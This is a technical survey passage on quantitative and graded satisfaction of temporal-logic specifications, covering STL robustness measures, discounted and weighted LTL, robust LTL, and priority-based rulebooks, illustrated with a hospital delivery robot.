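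Suppose that in run A the nearest person is 3.0 m away at the start, 1.1 m away at the closest point and 2.4 m away at the end. The margins at these three moments are 2.0, 0.1 and 1.4 m, and "always" takes the smallest, 0.1 m. Donzé and Maler note that the same rules give the ordinary verdict if each simple condition has the value +1 when true and −1 when false. The robustness value therefore changes only the numbers assigned to the simple conditions, not the logical structure of the formula.

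### What the sign and the size guarantee

A robustness value is sound if its sign gives the verdict, positive for traces that pass and negative for traces that fail. The standard value is sound except at 0, as Fainekos and Pappas point out, because a trace on the boundary has a margin of 0 whether or not the boundary counts as acceptable. For example, a robot whose closest approach is exactly 1.0 m satisfies "at least 1.0 m" and violates "more than 1.0 m", but its value is 0 for both.

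The size of the value indicates how much the measured quantities can change without changing the verdict. If a trace passes with value *r*, any other trace whose measured quantities all stay within *r* of the original at every moment also passes. The same holds for failures. Run A meets the clearance requirement by 0.1 m, so it still passes that requirement as long as every error in the measured distance is below 0.1 m.

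Fainekos and Pappas use this guarantee to draw conclusions about many traces from one. If disturbances can never move a system's trace by more than δ, and one simulated trace has a value above δ, then every trace the system can produce satisfies the specification. Unlike estimating the satisfaction probability, this method needs only one run, but it requires knowing δ.

The standard rules can understate the true margin, which Fainekos and Pappas define for a passing trace as its distance from the nearest trace that fails. They give the example of a quantity that stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each range leaves a margin of 1, so the rule for "or" returns 1. But together the ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the quantity could move by almost 2 before the trace failed. In a more extreme example, the formula "always at least 0 or at most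 0" is true of every trace, but a quantity that stays at 0 gets a robustness value of 0. The errors are on the cautious side, and they disappear for passing traces when the formula combines simple conditions using only "and" and "always", so the 0.1 m for run A's clearance is exact.

### Margins in space and margins in time

The standard value, which Donzé and Maler call space robustness, measures how far a quantity is from its threshold. It handles deadlines less well. Suppose a designer writes the delivery requirement as "eventually within 60 seconds, the remaining distance to the recipient is 0". If the robot in run C travels at 1 m per second, it is still 2 m short at the deadline, and the value is −2 m. A robot that broke down at that spot and never arrived would get the same value.

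Donzé and Maler illustrate the problem with three traces that must rise above 0 at some point in a time window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a single short spike, and one rises just before the window closes. All three reach the same maximum and so get the same value, although a slight delay would make the last one fail.

They therefore also define time robustness. For a simple condition at time *t*, the left value is how long the condition has had its current truth value, and the right value is how long it will keep it. Both are positive if the condition is true and negative if it is false. The usual minimum and maximum rules then give the values for compound conditions. A left value of *s* means that the verdict stays the same if events happen later by less than *s*, and a right value of *s* means the same for events that happen earlier.

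In run A, the robot arrives after 40 seconds. If it stays with the recipient, it has been there for 20 seconds when the deadline passes, so the left value of the delivery requirement is 20 seconds. In run C, the robot arrives two seconds after the deadline, which gives a right value of −2 seconds. Both values equal 60 − *T*, where *T* is the arrival time in seconds, so a designer can get the same result by comparing the arrival time with a threshold of 60 seconds.

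The margins in space and time trade off against each other. Donzé and Maler combine them by fixing a margin in space and computing how far the trace can shift in time while keeping that margin. A larger margin in space usually allows a smaller shift in time, so the result is a curve of possible pairs, much like the Pareto curves for satisfaction probabilities.

### Seconds against metres

With arrival time as a measured quantity, the hospital robot's specification has two margins, 60 − *T* in seconds and *d* − 1.0 in metres, where *d* is now the closest distance during the run. "And" takes the smaller number, even though one number counts seconds and the other counts metres. Dividing each margin by its threshold removes the units:

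| Run | Time margin | Clearance margin | Value in raw units | Value after dividing by the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 0.1 m | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 s | 1.0 m | 1.0 | 0.083 |
| C | −2 s | 1.0 m | −2 | −0.033 |
| D | 20 s | −0.8 m | −0.8 | −0.80 |

In raw units, B scores higher than A among the passing runs, and D scores higher than C among the failing runs. Division reverses both orders but leaves the verdicts unchanged. Measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres, with time still in seconds, has the same effect, because the values become 10, 5, −2 and −80.

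Any choice of scale sets a rate at which seconds count against metres. The rate determines the ranking as follows:

| Clearance that counts as much as one second | Order of the runs, best first |
|---|---|
| less than 2 cm | A, B, C, D |
| between 2 and 40 cm | B, A, C, D |
| more than 40 cm | B, A, D, C |

Raw units make one second count as much as one metre, which is why a robot that nearly hits somebody ranks above one that is two seconds late. Dividing by the thresholds makes one second count as much as about 1.7 cm. That may suit a ward waiting for blood, but a rate in the middle row would probably be better for a ward where patients are learning to walk again. Every positive scale leaves the signs unchanged and so satisfies soundness equally well, which means that choosing one is a value judgement, whether or not the designer makes it deliberately.

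Dividing by the thresholds makes the relative weight of seconds and metres depend on where the thresholds are set. If the hospital relaxed the deadline to 120 seconds, each second would count for half as much against a metre as before, even though nobody had changed their mind about lateness or safety.

Another option is to divide each quantity by the range of values it can take. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021) reports that this isn't straightforward for robot arms, because the boundaries of an arm's reach are complicated to obtain. Even with known boundaries, the rate would depend on how far the arm can reach, which has little to do with how much a miss matters to anyone. Designers can also fit the weights to users' choices, which brings in a learned preference.

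Mixed units also weaken the guarantee against disturbance. In raw units, run A has a value of 0.1, which guarantees a pass if the clearance changes by less than 0.1 m and the arrival time by less than 0.1 s. The run could arrive 20 seconds later and still pass. Keeping the two margins separate preserves this information but doesn't give the designer a ranking of the runs.

### Shadowing and the mean-based alternative

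Taking the minimum also discards information about every condition except the worst. If the robot in run D gets a little faster or slower, the run's value stays at −0.8. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. It matters most when a learning algorithm uses the value as its reward. If an agent fails five conditions by the same amount and then improves on four of them, the minimum doesn't change, so the algorithm gets no extra reward for the improvement.

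"Always" has the same weakness because it is a minimum over time. A robot that comes too close to someone for half a second gets the same value as one that stays equally close for a minute.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the minimum with averages. If all *M* margins are positive, "and" returns a geometric mean,

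[(1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂) … (1 + ρ_M)]^(1/*M*) − 1.

If any margin is zero or negative, the mean-based rule returns the arithmetic mean of the shortfalls, counting every positive margin as 0. (Varnai and Dimarogonas print this case with the positive margins in place of the shortfalls, which must be a misprint, since the result would not be sound.) Under the minimum, a margin of 1 together with four margins of 10 scores 1, the same as five margins of 1. The mean-based rule gives about 6.8 for the first set and 1 for the second.

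Mehdipour and colleagues conclude that their value gives a better score of satisfaction or violation than the standard one, both for monitoring and for controlling a system. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the idea to continuous time, using integrals instead of sums.

With each margin divided by its threshold, the mean-based values for the four hospital runs are 0.21 for A, 0.47 for B, −0.017 for C and −0.40 for D. B now ranks above A, although the minimum on the same scale ranks A first. Choosing a rule for combining margins therefore also involves a value judgement about how far a large margin on one requirement can make up for a small margin on another.

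Averaging over time involves a similar judgement. Suppose that over 40 seconds, one robot is 0.8 m too close for two seconds and another is 0.1 m too close for 20 seconds. Their average shortfalls are 0.04 m and 0.05 m, so the first robot scores better despite nearly colliding. Their minimum margins are −0.8 m and −0.1 m, so using the minimum ranks the first robot worse, as most hospitals would want.

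The mean-based value also no longer guarantees that a run will tolerate any disturbance smaller than that value. Run B scores 0.47, but its time margin is only 0.083 on the same scale, so a change much smaller than 0.47 could make it fail. The value also jumps at the threshold. With 1.0 m of spare clearance, a robot that arrives at exactly 60 seconds scores 0, and one that arrives a tenth of a second earlier scores about 0.41.

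### Why no version of "and" has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no rule for "and" can be all three of sound, idempotent, and smooth enough for gradient-based optimisation. A rule is idempotent if combining a value with itself returns the same value. Their proof uses only two margins, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with *A*(ρ₁, ρ₂) denoting the combined value.

1. Let ρ₁ be 0 and ρ₂ be positive. By soundness, *A* changes sign as ρ₁ passes through 0. By continuity, *A*(0, ρ₂) must therefore equal 0 for every positive ρ₂.
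2. *A* thus stays at 0 as ρ₂ shrinks towards 0, so its rate of change with respect to ρ₂ at the point (0, 0) is 0. The same argument with the margins swapped gives a rate of 0 with respect to ρ₁.
3. If *A* is smooth at (0, 0), these two rates determine its value nearby. For a small ε, *A*(ε, ε) is therefore 0 to first order.
4. By idempotence, *A*(ε, ε) = ε, which contradicts the previous step.

Every rule has to give something up. The minimum has a kink where the two margins are equal. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, describe two common smooth substitutes, and both sacrifice soundness. One uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials,

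−(1/τ) ln(*e*^(−τρ₁) + *e*^(−τρ₂)),

where a larger τ brings the result closer to the true minimum. With τ = 10, two conditions that each pass by 0.05 get a combined value of −0.019. The other substitute is an average that gives the smaller margin more weight. It is idempotent, but with τ = 10 a failure by 0.01 together with a pass by 0.1 comes out at +0.017. Dhonthi and colleagues also discuss a smooth metric that they call sound, in the sense that its value is positive only if the trace passes. This is half of soundness, because a trace that passes narrowly may still get a negative value, so the metric doesn't contradict the proof.

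Varnai and Dimarogonas settle for a weaker form of smoothness and list six properties that they want from "and" when its value serves as a reward:

- Soundness.
- Idempotence, together with indifference to the order of the conditions.
- Weak smoothness: the value is continuous, and so is its gradient wherever a single margin is the smallest.
- Shadow-lifting: when all margins are equal and not 0, raising any one of them raises the value.
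- Boundedness: the value lies between the smallest and the largest margin.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all margins by the same positive number multiplies the value by that number.

The minimum lacks shadow-lifting, and the mean-based rule lacks weak smoothness and scale invariance. Varnai and Dimarogonas also mark the minimum as failing weak smoothness, but it seems to meet their definition, because wherever a single margin is smallest, the minimum equals that margin. Switching from metres to centimetres rescales the margin in metres but not the one in seconds, so scale invariance does not solve the problem of seconds and metres.

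A rule with all six properties exists, but its combined value must sometimes fall as one condition improves. Suppose one condition fails by 1. If the other also fails by 1, the combined value is −1 by idempotence. Shadow-lifting requires this value to rise when the second condition improves slightly, but it must fall back towards −1 as the second margin grows without limit.

Finally, soundness, boundedness and weak smoothness imply that when one margin is very close to 0 and the other is positive, the combined value almost equals the margin near 0. For example, *A*(−0.001, 1) is close to −0.001. By scale invariance, multiplying both margins by 1,000 also multiplies the combined value by 1,000, so *A*(−1, 1000) is close to −1. The combined value has therefore risen and then fallen while the second condition only improved. This makes the rule non-monotone, which means that better performance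 can lower the score.

The rule that Varnai and Dimarogonas propose shows this in practice. For a failing trace, let *m* be the smallest margin and let *u*ᵢ = (ρᵢ − *m*)/|*m*| be the amount by which each margin exceeds it, relative to its size. The combined value is

*m* · Σ *e*^(−(1+ν)*u*ᵢ) / Σ *e*^(−ν*u*ᵢ),

where the designer chooses ν, and a larger ν brings the rule closer to the minimum. For a passing trace, the rule is a weighted average of the margins that favours the smallest.

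With ν = 3, the setting in their experiments, and margins divided by the thresholds, run D scores −0.79. A run that comes just as close to a person and also arrives 24 seconds late would score −0.74. The rule therefore ranks this second run above run D, although its clearance is the same and its punctuality is much worse.

This would be unacceptable in a ranking of outcomes, because a hospital would not want a near collision to count for less when the delivery was also late. It is easier to defend in a training signal. Varnai and Dimarogonas argue that their rule rewards small improvements in a condition more than very large ones, which encourages all the conditions to improve roughly together. Once every condition is met, the sign is correct regardless of how the learner got there.

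### An early comparison in simulation

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the standard value, the mean-based value and their own on one simulated task. A robot with limited speed starts midway between two small circular regions. It must keep returning to both, visiting each within four seconds after any moment in the first six seconds. It should also use as little energy as possible. The learning algorithm can settle on either of two solutions, but one requires the robot to cross between the regions faster than it can move.

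The algorithm tries random variations of a control sequence, scores the resulting traces, and shifts the sequence towards the better ones. Varnai and Dimarogonas explain the method at more length in *Guided Policy Improvement for Satisfying STL Tasks using Funnel Adaptation* (2020), where they note that an STL robustness value is generally available only at the end of a run. A separate controller can guide the search by pushing the margin of each simple condition above a curve that rises over time. They ran the algorithm 25 times for each combination of robustness value and guidance, and report how often it found a feasible solution:

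| Robustness value | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (minimum) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean-based | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Without guidance, the standard value did best, despite shadowing. In the runs that succeeded, however, the new value reached satisfaction 20–25% sooner than the standard value. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the mean-based value did badly because the learning method handles its jump at the threshold poorly, and because it gives too much reward for large gains on a single condition. They add that it was designed for a different purpose, to make behaviour more robust to noise.

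These are early results from one simple task. Without guidance, the standard value succeeded in 21 runs and the new one in 15, a gap that chance could plausibly produce (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.11). Under weak guidance, the drop to 7 successes out of 25 for the mean-based value is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may be specific to this algorithm. Varnai and Dimarogonas themselves use the standard value in their paper on funnel adaptation.

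Dhonthi and colleagues obtained a different order with a simulated robot arm that had to reach three regions in three time windows. They used two general-purpose optimisers and allowed about 60 attempts per experiment. With Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the score to choose the next attempt, 12.7% of attempts satisfied the whole specification under the standard value, 20.0% under the mean-based value, 27.4% under that of Varnai and Dimarogonas and 29.9% under the smooth metric. With an evolutionary optimiser, no value led to success in more than 6.7% of attempts. They don't report how much the results varied across repeated experiments, so small differences mean little, but the mean-based value did better than the standard one with Bayesian optimisation. Which value trains best seems to depend on the task and the optimiser.

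### Tools that compute gradients

Recent software makes robustness values easy to use in machine learning. Gradient-based optimisation requires calculating how the value would change if each point of the trace moved slightly. An earlier library, STLCG, computed this by working backwards through the trace one step at a time. STLCG++, a library by Kapoor and colleagues, instead processes all time steps at once, using masks like those in transformer networks to select the part of the trace each operator needs. On graphics processors, it cut computation time by around 95% in one programming framework and 85% in another, for traces of up to 512 steps.

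The library accepts either the exact minimum and maximum or smooth substitutes. Kapoor and colleagues say it can easily support newer approximations that preserve soundness. Users commonly start an optimisation with a small τ and increase it, so that the smooth value is close to the exact one by the end.

STLCG++ can also adjust the time limits in a formula. In one example, a simulated robot must stay inside a region for an interval of time and also reach a goal, and the optimiser chooses the path and the interval together. The objective penalises negative robustness but doesn't reward positive robustness, so the specification is graded while the robot fails it and Boolean once the robot meets it. Separate terms reward a longer stay and lower effort. Kapoor and colleagues set the weights of these terms by hand, which they admit can be tedious, so another part of the objective still depends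 on exchange rates.

A graded signal does not ensure that the result satisfies the specification. Kapoor and colleagues used robustness values to steer a diffusion model, which generates a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In batches of 128 trajectories, 52.34% satisfied one formula and 62.50% another, so users of such a generator still have to check each trajectory against the Boolean specification.

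## Temporal logics with designer-chosen grades of satisfaction

Margins work for requirements about measured quantities, such as distance or time, but many requirements don't involve such quantities. A server either grants a request or denies it, and a cleaning robot either cleans the bedroom or doesn't, but a designer may still prefer some of these outcomes to others. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, distinguish two aspects of quality that a formula might grade: the relative importance of the parts of a specification, and how long the agent takes to fulfil them. In both cases, the formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each trace, computed using functions the designer chooses.

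### Weighing goals in LTL[F]

*Formally Reasoning About Quality*, by the same three researchers, introduced the logic LTL[F], which handles relative importance. Its basic propositions are still either true (1) or false (0). "And" and "or" take the minimum and maximum as before, and "not" turns a value *v* into 1 − *v*. The F stands for a set of further functions that the designer adds, each of which maps one or more values between 0 and 1 to a single value in the same range.

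Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that should clean two rooms, of which the bedroom matters more. The designer adds a weighted sum:

0.3 × (eventually clean the living room) + 0.7 × (eventually clean the bedroom).

A trace scores 1 if the robot cleans both rooms, 0.7 if it cleans only the bedroom, 0.3 if it cleans only the living room, and 0 if it cleans neither.

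The same technique can rank all four runs of the hospital robot. Suppose the designer gives a weight of 0.6 to keeping 1.0 m from people, 0.3 to arriving within 60 seconds, and 0.1 to keeping 1.5 m from people. Run B then scores 1, A scores 0.9, C scores 0.7 and D scores 0.3. Run A loses only 0.1 for not keeping 1.5 m away, whereas it failed when the designer raised the minimum distance.

The sizes of the weights matter more as goals are added. With two goals, the order of the outcomes depends only on which weight is larger, so weights of 0.3 and 0.7 rank the vacuum cleaner's traces the same way as 0.1 and 0.9. Camacho and colleagues also mention a home robot that should cook dinner, wash the dishes and do the laundry before its battery dies, with dinner most important and dishes next. Weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 fit that order, and so do 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. But under the first set, cooking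 dinner alone scores 0.6 and doing the other two chores scores 0.4, while the second set reverses those scores.

Almagor and colleagues define a system's value as the lowest value among all its possible behaviours. The user picks a threshold and checks whether every behaviour reaches it. For the hospital robot, a threshold of 0.9 amounts to the original Boolean specification, while a threshold of 0.6 requires only that the robot always keep 1.0 m away. The checking algorithm builds an automaton that accepts the traces below the threshold, then searches for a system behaviour that this automaton accepts. If it finds one, it returns that behaviour as a counterexample.

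Because this is a worst-case standard, a robot that comes too close to someone once in a million runs has the same value as one that does so daily, even though their probabilities of satisfying the specification differ greatly.

### Discounting late responses

An ordinary "eventually" has the value 1 however long the agent takes. A designer could add a deadline, or several deadlines with different grades, but Almagor and colleagues object that this divides the future into a finite number of zones, while the difference between near and far is gradual. They add versions of "eventually" and "until" that use a discounting function η, which must decrease at every step and approach 0. If a condition has value *v*ᵢ after *i* steps, discounted "eventually" takes the largest of the products η(*i*) × *v*ᵢ. The value of a single response then depends on the wait:

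| Steps until the response | Ordinary "eventually" | η(*i*) = 0.9^*i* | η(*i*) = 1/(*i* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.349 | 0.091 |
| no response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike rewards, discounted values do not add up over time. If the specification is "always, if there is a request, then eventually a response" with a discounted "eventually", the value depends on the longest wait. A server that answers 99 requests immediately and the hundredth after ten steps scores 0.349, the same as a server that takes ten steps every time.

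Discounting "always" makes later violations count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a robot that must always stay out of the operating theatre scores 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if it enters after three steps and 0.651 if it enters after ten. Most hospitals would probably not want this, and they can use the ordinary "always" instead, because the logic keeps the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones. Almagor and colleagues contrast their logic with an earlier discounted version of LTL, which replaced the ordinary operators and so could not express a plain "eventually".

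A discounted formula can take infinitely many values, but checking whether its value reaches a threshold requires only a finite search. With a factor of 0.9, a response after six steps is worth 0.531 and one after seven steps is worth 0.478, so a value of at least 0.5 means a response within six steps. After that, the algorithm doesn't need to track the delay any further. For exponential discounting, checking a threshold is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, as is ordinary LTL checking. For a single response, each threshold is therefore equivalent to a deadline. The grades help a designer who doesn't know in advance which deadline the system can meet and wants to find the best one.

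### Averaging and discounting together

Checking also stays in PSPACE when LTL is extended with an averaging operator alone. But Almagor and colleagues prove that combining averaging with discounting makes checking undecidable, even with a single discounting function, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every formula and system.

The reason is that the combination can test whether two waits of any length are exactly equal. Suppose one wait lasts *i* steps and the next lasts *j* steps, with discounted values η(*i*) and η(*j*). The formula averages each value with the negation of the other and takes the smaller result:

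min{ [η(*i*) + 1 − η(*j*)]/2, [η(*j*) + 1 − η(*i*)]/2 } = 1/2 − |η(*i*) − η(*j*)|/2.

This is 0.5 if the waits are equal and less otherwise. With a factor of 0.9, for example, waits of three and four steps give about 0.464.

A trace can record the run of a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose only memory is two counters, by writing each counter as a string of repeated symbols. Comparing the lengths of successive strings shows whether the machine updated its counters correctly. An algorithm that could check all such formulas could therefore determine whether any given two-counter machine halts, which is known to be impossible.

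A designer can still multiply a value by a constant. In an example from Almagor and colleagues, a response in the same step as the request is worth 1 and a response one step later is worth 2/3. They show that checking remains decidable when such constants are added to discounting. The impossibility result also relies on traces having no length limit. If every run ends within a fixed number of steps, as the hospital robot's do, an algorithm can in principle examine all the possible traces.

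### Building an agent with the best guaranteed grade

Synthesis algorithms construct a system rather than check an existing one. The algorithm models the task as a game in which the environment and the agent take turns, and searches for a strategy with which the agent succeeds whatever the environment does. Camacho and colleagues study this game for finite traces, where the agent also decides when to stop.

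The obvious aim is to find the strategy with the highest worst-case value. An LTL[F] formula of length *n* takes at most 2^*n* values, so the algorithm can try them from highest to lowest and stop at the first one the agent can guarantee.

Camacho and colleagues point out that this criterion doesn't require an agent to take advantage of good luck. In their example, the environment moves first. After one move the agent gets 0 whatever it does, and after the other it can choose between 1 and 0. Every strategy has a guaranteed value of 0, so a strategy that chooses 0 over 1 counts as optimal. The hospital robot would have the same problem. If a bed sometimes blocks the corridor, the best value the robot can guarantee under the weights above is 0.7, by waiting and arriving late. A robot that dawdles in an empty corridor also gets 0.7, so it counts as optimal too.

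They therefore call a strategy strongly optimal if no other strategy could guarantee a higher value from any point that both can reach. Their algorithm runs the games for the different values in parallel and, after each move by the environment, plays for the highest value it can still guarantee. Under this criterion, the hospital robot must arrive on time whenever it can be sure of doing so safely.

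Constructing either kind of strategy takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does ordinary LTL synthesis. These results cover two common types of assumption about the environment, "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens", and combinations of the two.

Such assumptions are tricky to use with finite traces. Designers usually write "if the assumption holds, then the goal holds". Suppose the assumption is that whenever a signal is on, it is also on in the next step. If the agent stops while the signal is on, there is no next step, so the assumption is false and the agent satisfies the specification without reaching the goal. Camacho and colleagues prevent this by evaluating the assumption over an infinite future, since the environment continues to exist after the program ends.

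### Robust LTL and its five truth values

The designer need not supply any numbers in robust LTL, which Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, propose for grading violations. Its formulas look like those of LTL, but each has one of five truth values. For "always *p*" these are:

| How often *p* holds | Truth value |
|---|---|
| at every step | 1111 |
| at every step from some point on, after at least one failure | 0111 |
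| infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | 0011 |
| at least once, but only finitely often | 0001 |
| never | 0000 |

The four digits record whether "always *p*", "eventually always *p*", "infinitely often *p*" and "at least once *p*" are true. Only 1111 counts as true, and Tabuada and Neider call the other four values shades of false. They justify having exactly five values by treating "always *p*" as a count of how often *p* holds and fails. If order is ignored, LTL formulas that use only "always" and "eventually" cannot distinguish one failure from ten, so they can separate only five cases.

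Robust LTL is meant to fix a weakness of specifications of the form "if the environment does this, the system does that". In ordinary LTL, if the environment violates the assumption even once, any system behaviour satisfies the specification. In robust LTL, "always *p* implies always *q*" is fully true only if the guarantee's truth value is at least as high as the assumption's. If *p* fails a few times and then holds forever, *q* must also hold forever from some point on.

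*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to branching-time logics, which describe what could happen from each point as well as what does happen. In its example, an office robot must always be able to return to its dock in one step, assuming that people never visit the dock. If people visit a few times and then stay away, the robot must eventually regain this ability permanently.

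Tabuada and Neider describe quality as the dual of robustness. Robustness grades the ways "always *p*" can fail, since it can succeed in only one way. Quality would grade the ways "eventually *p*" can succeed, since it fails only if *p* never happens. The same five values would be used in the same order, but only 0000 would be false, and 0001 to 1111 would be increasingly good ways of being true. Negation, which turns every shade of false into 1111 in robust LTL, would instead have to turn every grade of true into 0000. Tabuada and Neider only sketch this second logic, and they leave open whether a single logic could grade both failures and successes. The hospital would need such a logic to rank C above D and B above A.

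### The cost of grading

Most of these logics are no harder to use than their Boolean counterparts, at least in terms of worst-case complexity:

| Logic | Checking a system | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE | doubly exponential time |
| LTL with averaging | PSPACE | doubly exponential time (on finite traces) |
| LTL with exponential discounting | PSPACE | partial solution |
| LTL with averaging and discounting | undecidable | undecidable |
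| Robust LTL | PSPACE | doubly exponential time |
| Robust computation tree logic | polynomial time | exponential time |

For discounting, Almagor and colleagues give a partial solution: if some system keeps every behaviour strictly above a threshold, their algorithm produces a system whose behaviours all at least reach it. Synthesis with both averaging and discounting is undecidable because, in the special case where the system controls nothing, it amounts to deciding whether a formula exceeds a threshold on every possible trace, which they prove undecidable.

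Nayak and colleagues conclude that robustness comes "for free" in branching-time logics because the complexity classes stay the same, but two problems in the same class can need very different amounts of computation. The standard automaton for an LTL formula with *n* subformulas has up to about 2^*n* states, and the one for robust LTL has up to about 5^*n*. For ten subformulas, these bounds are roughly 1,000 and 9.8 million states, and each further subformula multiplies the ratio between them by 2.5.

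### How arbitrary the designer's numbers are

Tabuada and Neider object that the approach of Almagor, Boker and Kupferman depends on numbers supplied by the designer, and that it uses the minimum for "and" without asking whether this suits quality. For values *a* and *b*, two other standard choices are the product *ab* and max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). Suppose one system achieves 0.7 on each of two goals and another achieves 0.6 and 1. The minimum ranks the first system higher, by 0.7 to 0.6, but the product ranks the second higher, by 0.6 to 0.49, as does the third rule, by 0.6 to 0.4. Nayak and colleagues add that the numbers required by earlier methods for making specifications robust are often "tedious and hard to obtain".

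The natural reply is that these numbers are visible. Anyone who reads the vacuum cleaner's formula can see that the bedroom counts for 0.7, dispute that value, change it and run the check again. Readers can't inspect a reward fitted to demonstrations in the same way. Almagor and colleagues want users to set such values according to how important they consider security, maintainability or running time.

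A designer can understand a number in a formula without knowing which behaviour it will favour. Almagor and colleagues describe a disk on which bits flip at random and a repair procedure that causes errors at first but fixes more of them the longer it runs. Their formula rewards long repairs and short waits between them, with a discounting function for each. If both functions use a factor of 0.9 and each repair begins in the step after the last one ends, a repair of *r* steps scores 0.9^*r* × (1 − 0.9^*r*), which is highest at *r* = 7. With a factor of 0.99, the best repair lasts 69 steps. Both formulas look reasonable, but an engineer can't tell from either of them which repair time the disk needs.

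The objection is therefore strongest when a formula trades one goal against another. If only one waiting time matters, every discounting function ranks the shorter wait higher, so the exact factor doesn't affect the ranking. When goals compete, a designer can vary the weights and see whether the preferred system changes. If it does, the choice of system depends on the weights, and somebody should be able to justify them.

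Robust LTL does not use numerical grades, but its ranking of behaviours still reflects value judgements. If the requirement is that a door always be locked, a door that stands open for a year and then stays locked forever gets 0111, while a door that opens for one second every century, without end, gets 0011. Most building managers would prefer the second door, but robust LTL ranks the first one higher, and the designer has no number to adjust to change that order.

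## Ranking outcomes by priority instead of by number

A designer may be sure that clearance matters more than punctuality without being able to say how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth. Priority methods need only the rules' order of importance. When a robot cannot keep every rule, its planner breaks the less important ones first.

### Minimum-violation planning

Robotics researchers call this minimum-violation planning. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) describe a car that must reach its destination, stay in its lane and avoid collisions. If a parked car blocks the lane, leaving the lane briefly is better than hitting something. Their method takes a list of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward, and finds the trace whose satisfied formulas have the largest total reward. It needs one search,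 whereas testing every subset of ten formulas could take 1,024 searches.

The rewards are meant to express priorities, but adding them preserves the priority order only if each reward is larger than all the smaller ones combined. Otherwise, several less important formulas can together match or outweigh a more important one, as the home robot's chores did under one set of weights. The formulas also remain Boolean, so the total reward doesn't depend on how long a car stays across the lane boundary.

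In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) look at safety rules that a robot may have to break to complete its task. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) defines a "level of unsafety" for rules of each priority and compares traces in lexicographic order, so the highest-priority level decides and the next one matters only if there is a tie. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, notes that earlier temporal-logic methods with ranked rules measured each violation by how long it lasted.

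*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner that rounds rule violations to discrete levels and combines them into one number by shifting bits. For example, if two rules each have a violation level from 0 to 255, the planner can multiply the more important rule's level by 256 and add the other's. A one-level difference on the more important rule then outweighs any difference on the other, and an ordinary optimiser can minimise the combined number.

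### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, generalise these methods. They developed rulebooks for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that gives each trace a violation score, which is zero if the trace keeps the rule and grows with the size of the breach. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. It compares two traces *x* and *y* as follows:

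Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-priority rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

For *x* to be at least as good as *y*, each rule that *x* breaks worse than *y* must have a higher-priority rule that *x* breaks less. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is a preorder: every trace is at least as good as itself, and if *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. This rules out cycles in which each trace is strictly better than the next. Two traces tie only if they have the same score on every rule. If the priorities rank all the rules from highest to lowest, with no ties, the result is the lexicographic order.

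For the hospital robot, suppose the 1.0 m clearance rule ranks above the 60-second deadline. The last column gives the scores for a possible third rule:

| Run | Shortfall from 1.0 m | Lateness | Shortfall from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.4 m |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 s | 0 |
| D | 0.8 m | 0 | 1.3 m |

With the first two rules, A and B tie for first place, C comes next and D is last. Adding the 1.5 m rule as the lowest priority puts B above A and doesn't change the rest of the order. A still ranks above C because C breaks the deadline, which outranks the new rule. The hospital can rank both the passing and the failing runs without choosing weights.

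Putting the new rule at the top of the rulebook would give the order B, C, A, D, so a late run would beat an acceptable one. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others, or adding a priority between two unranked rules, never reverses an existing strict ranking. They suggest that a regulator could write a base rulebook for manufacturers to refine.

Measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres, or squaring every shortfall, doesn't change these rankings, because the method never compares seconds with metres. The designer must still decide what counts as a worse breach of a given rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring either the time spent above the limit or that time multiplied by the largest excess. A car that does 60 km/h for 10 seconds scores 10 on the first measure and 150 on the second. One that does 50 km/h for 20 seconds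 scores 20 and 100, so the two measures rank the cars differently.

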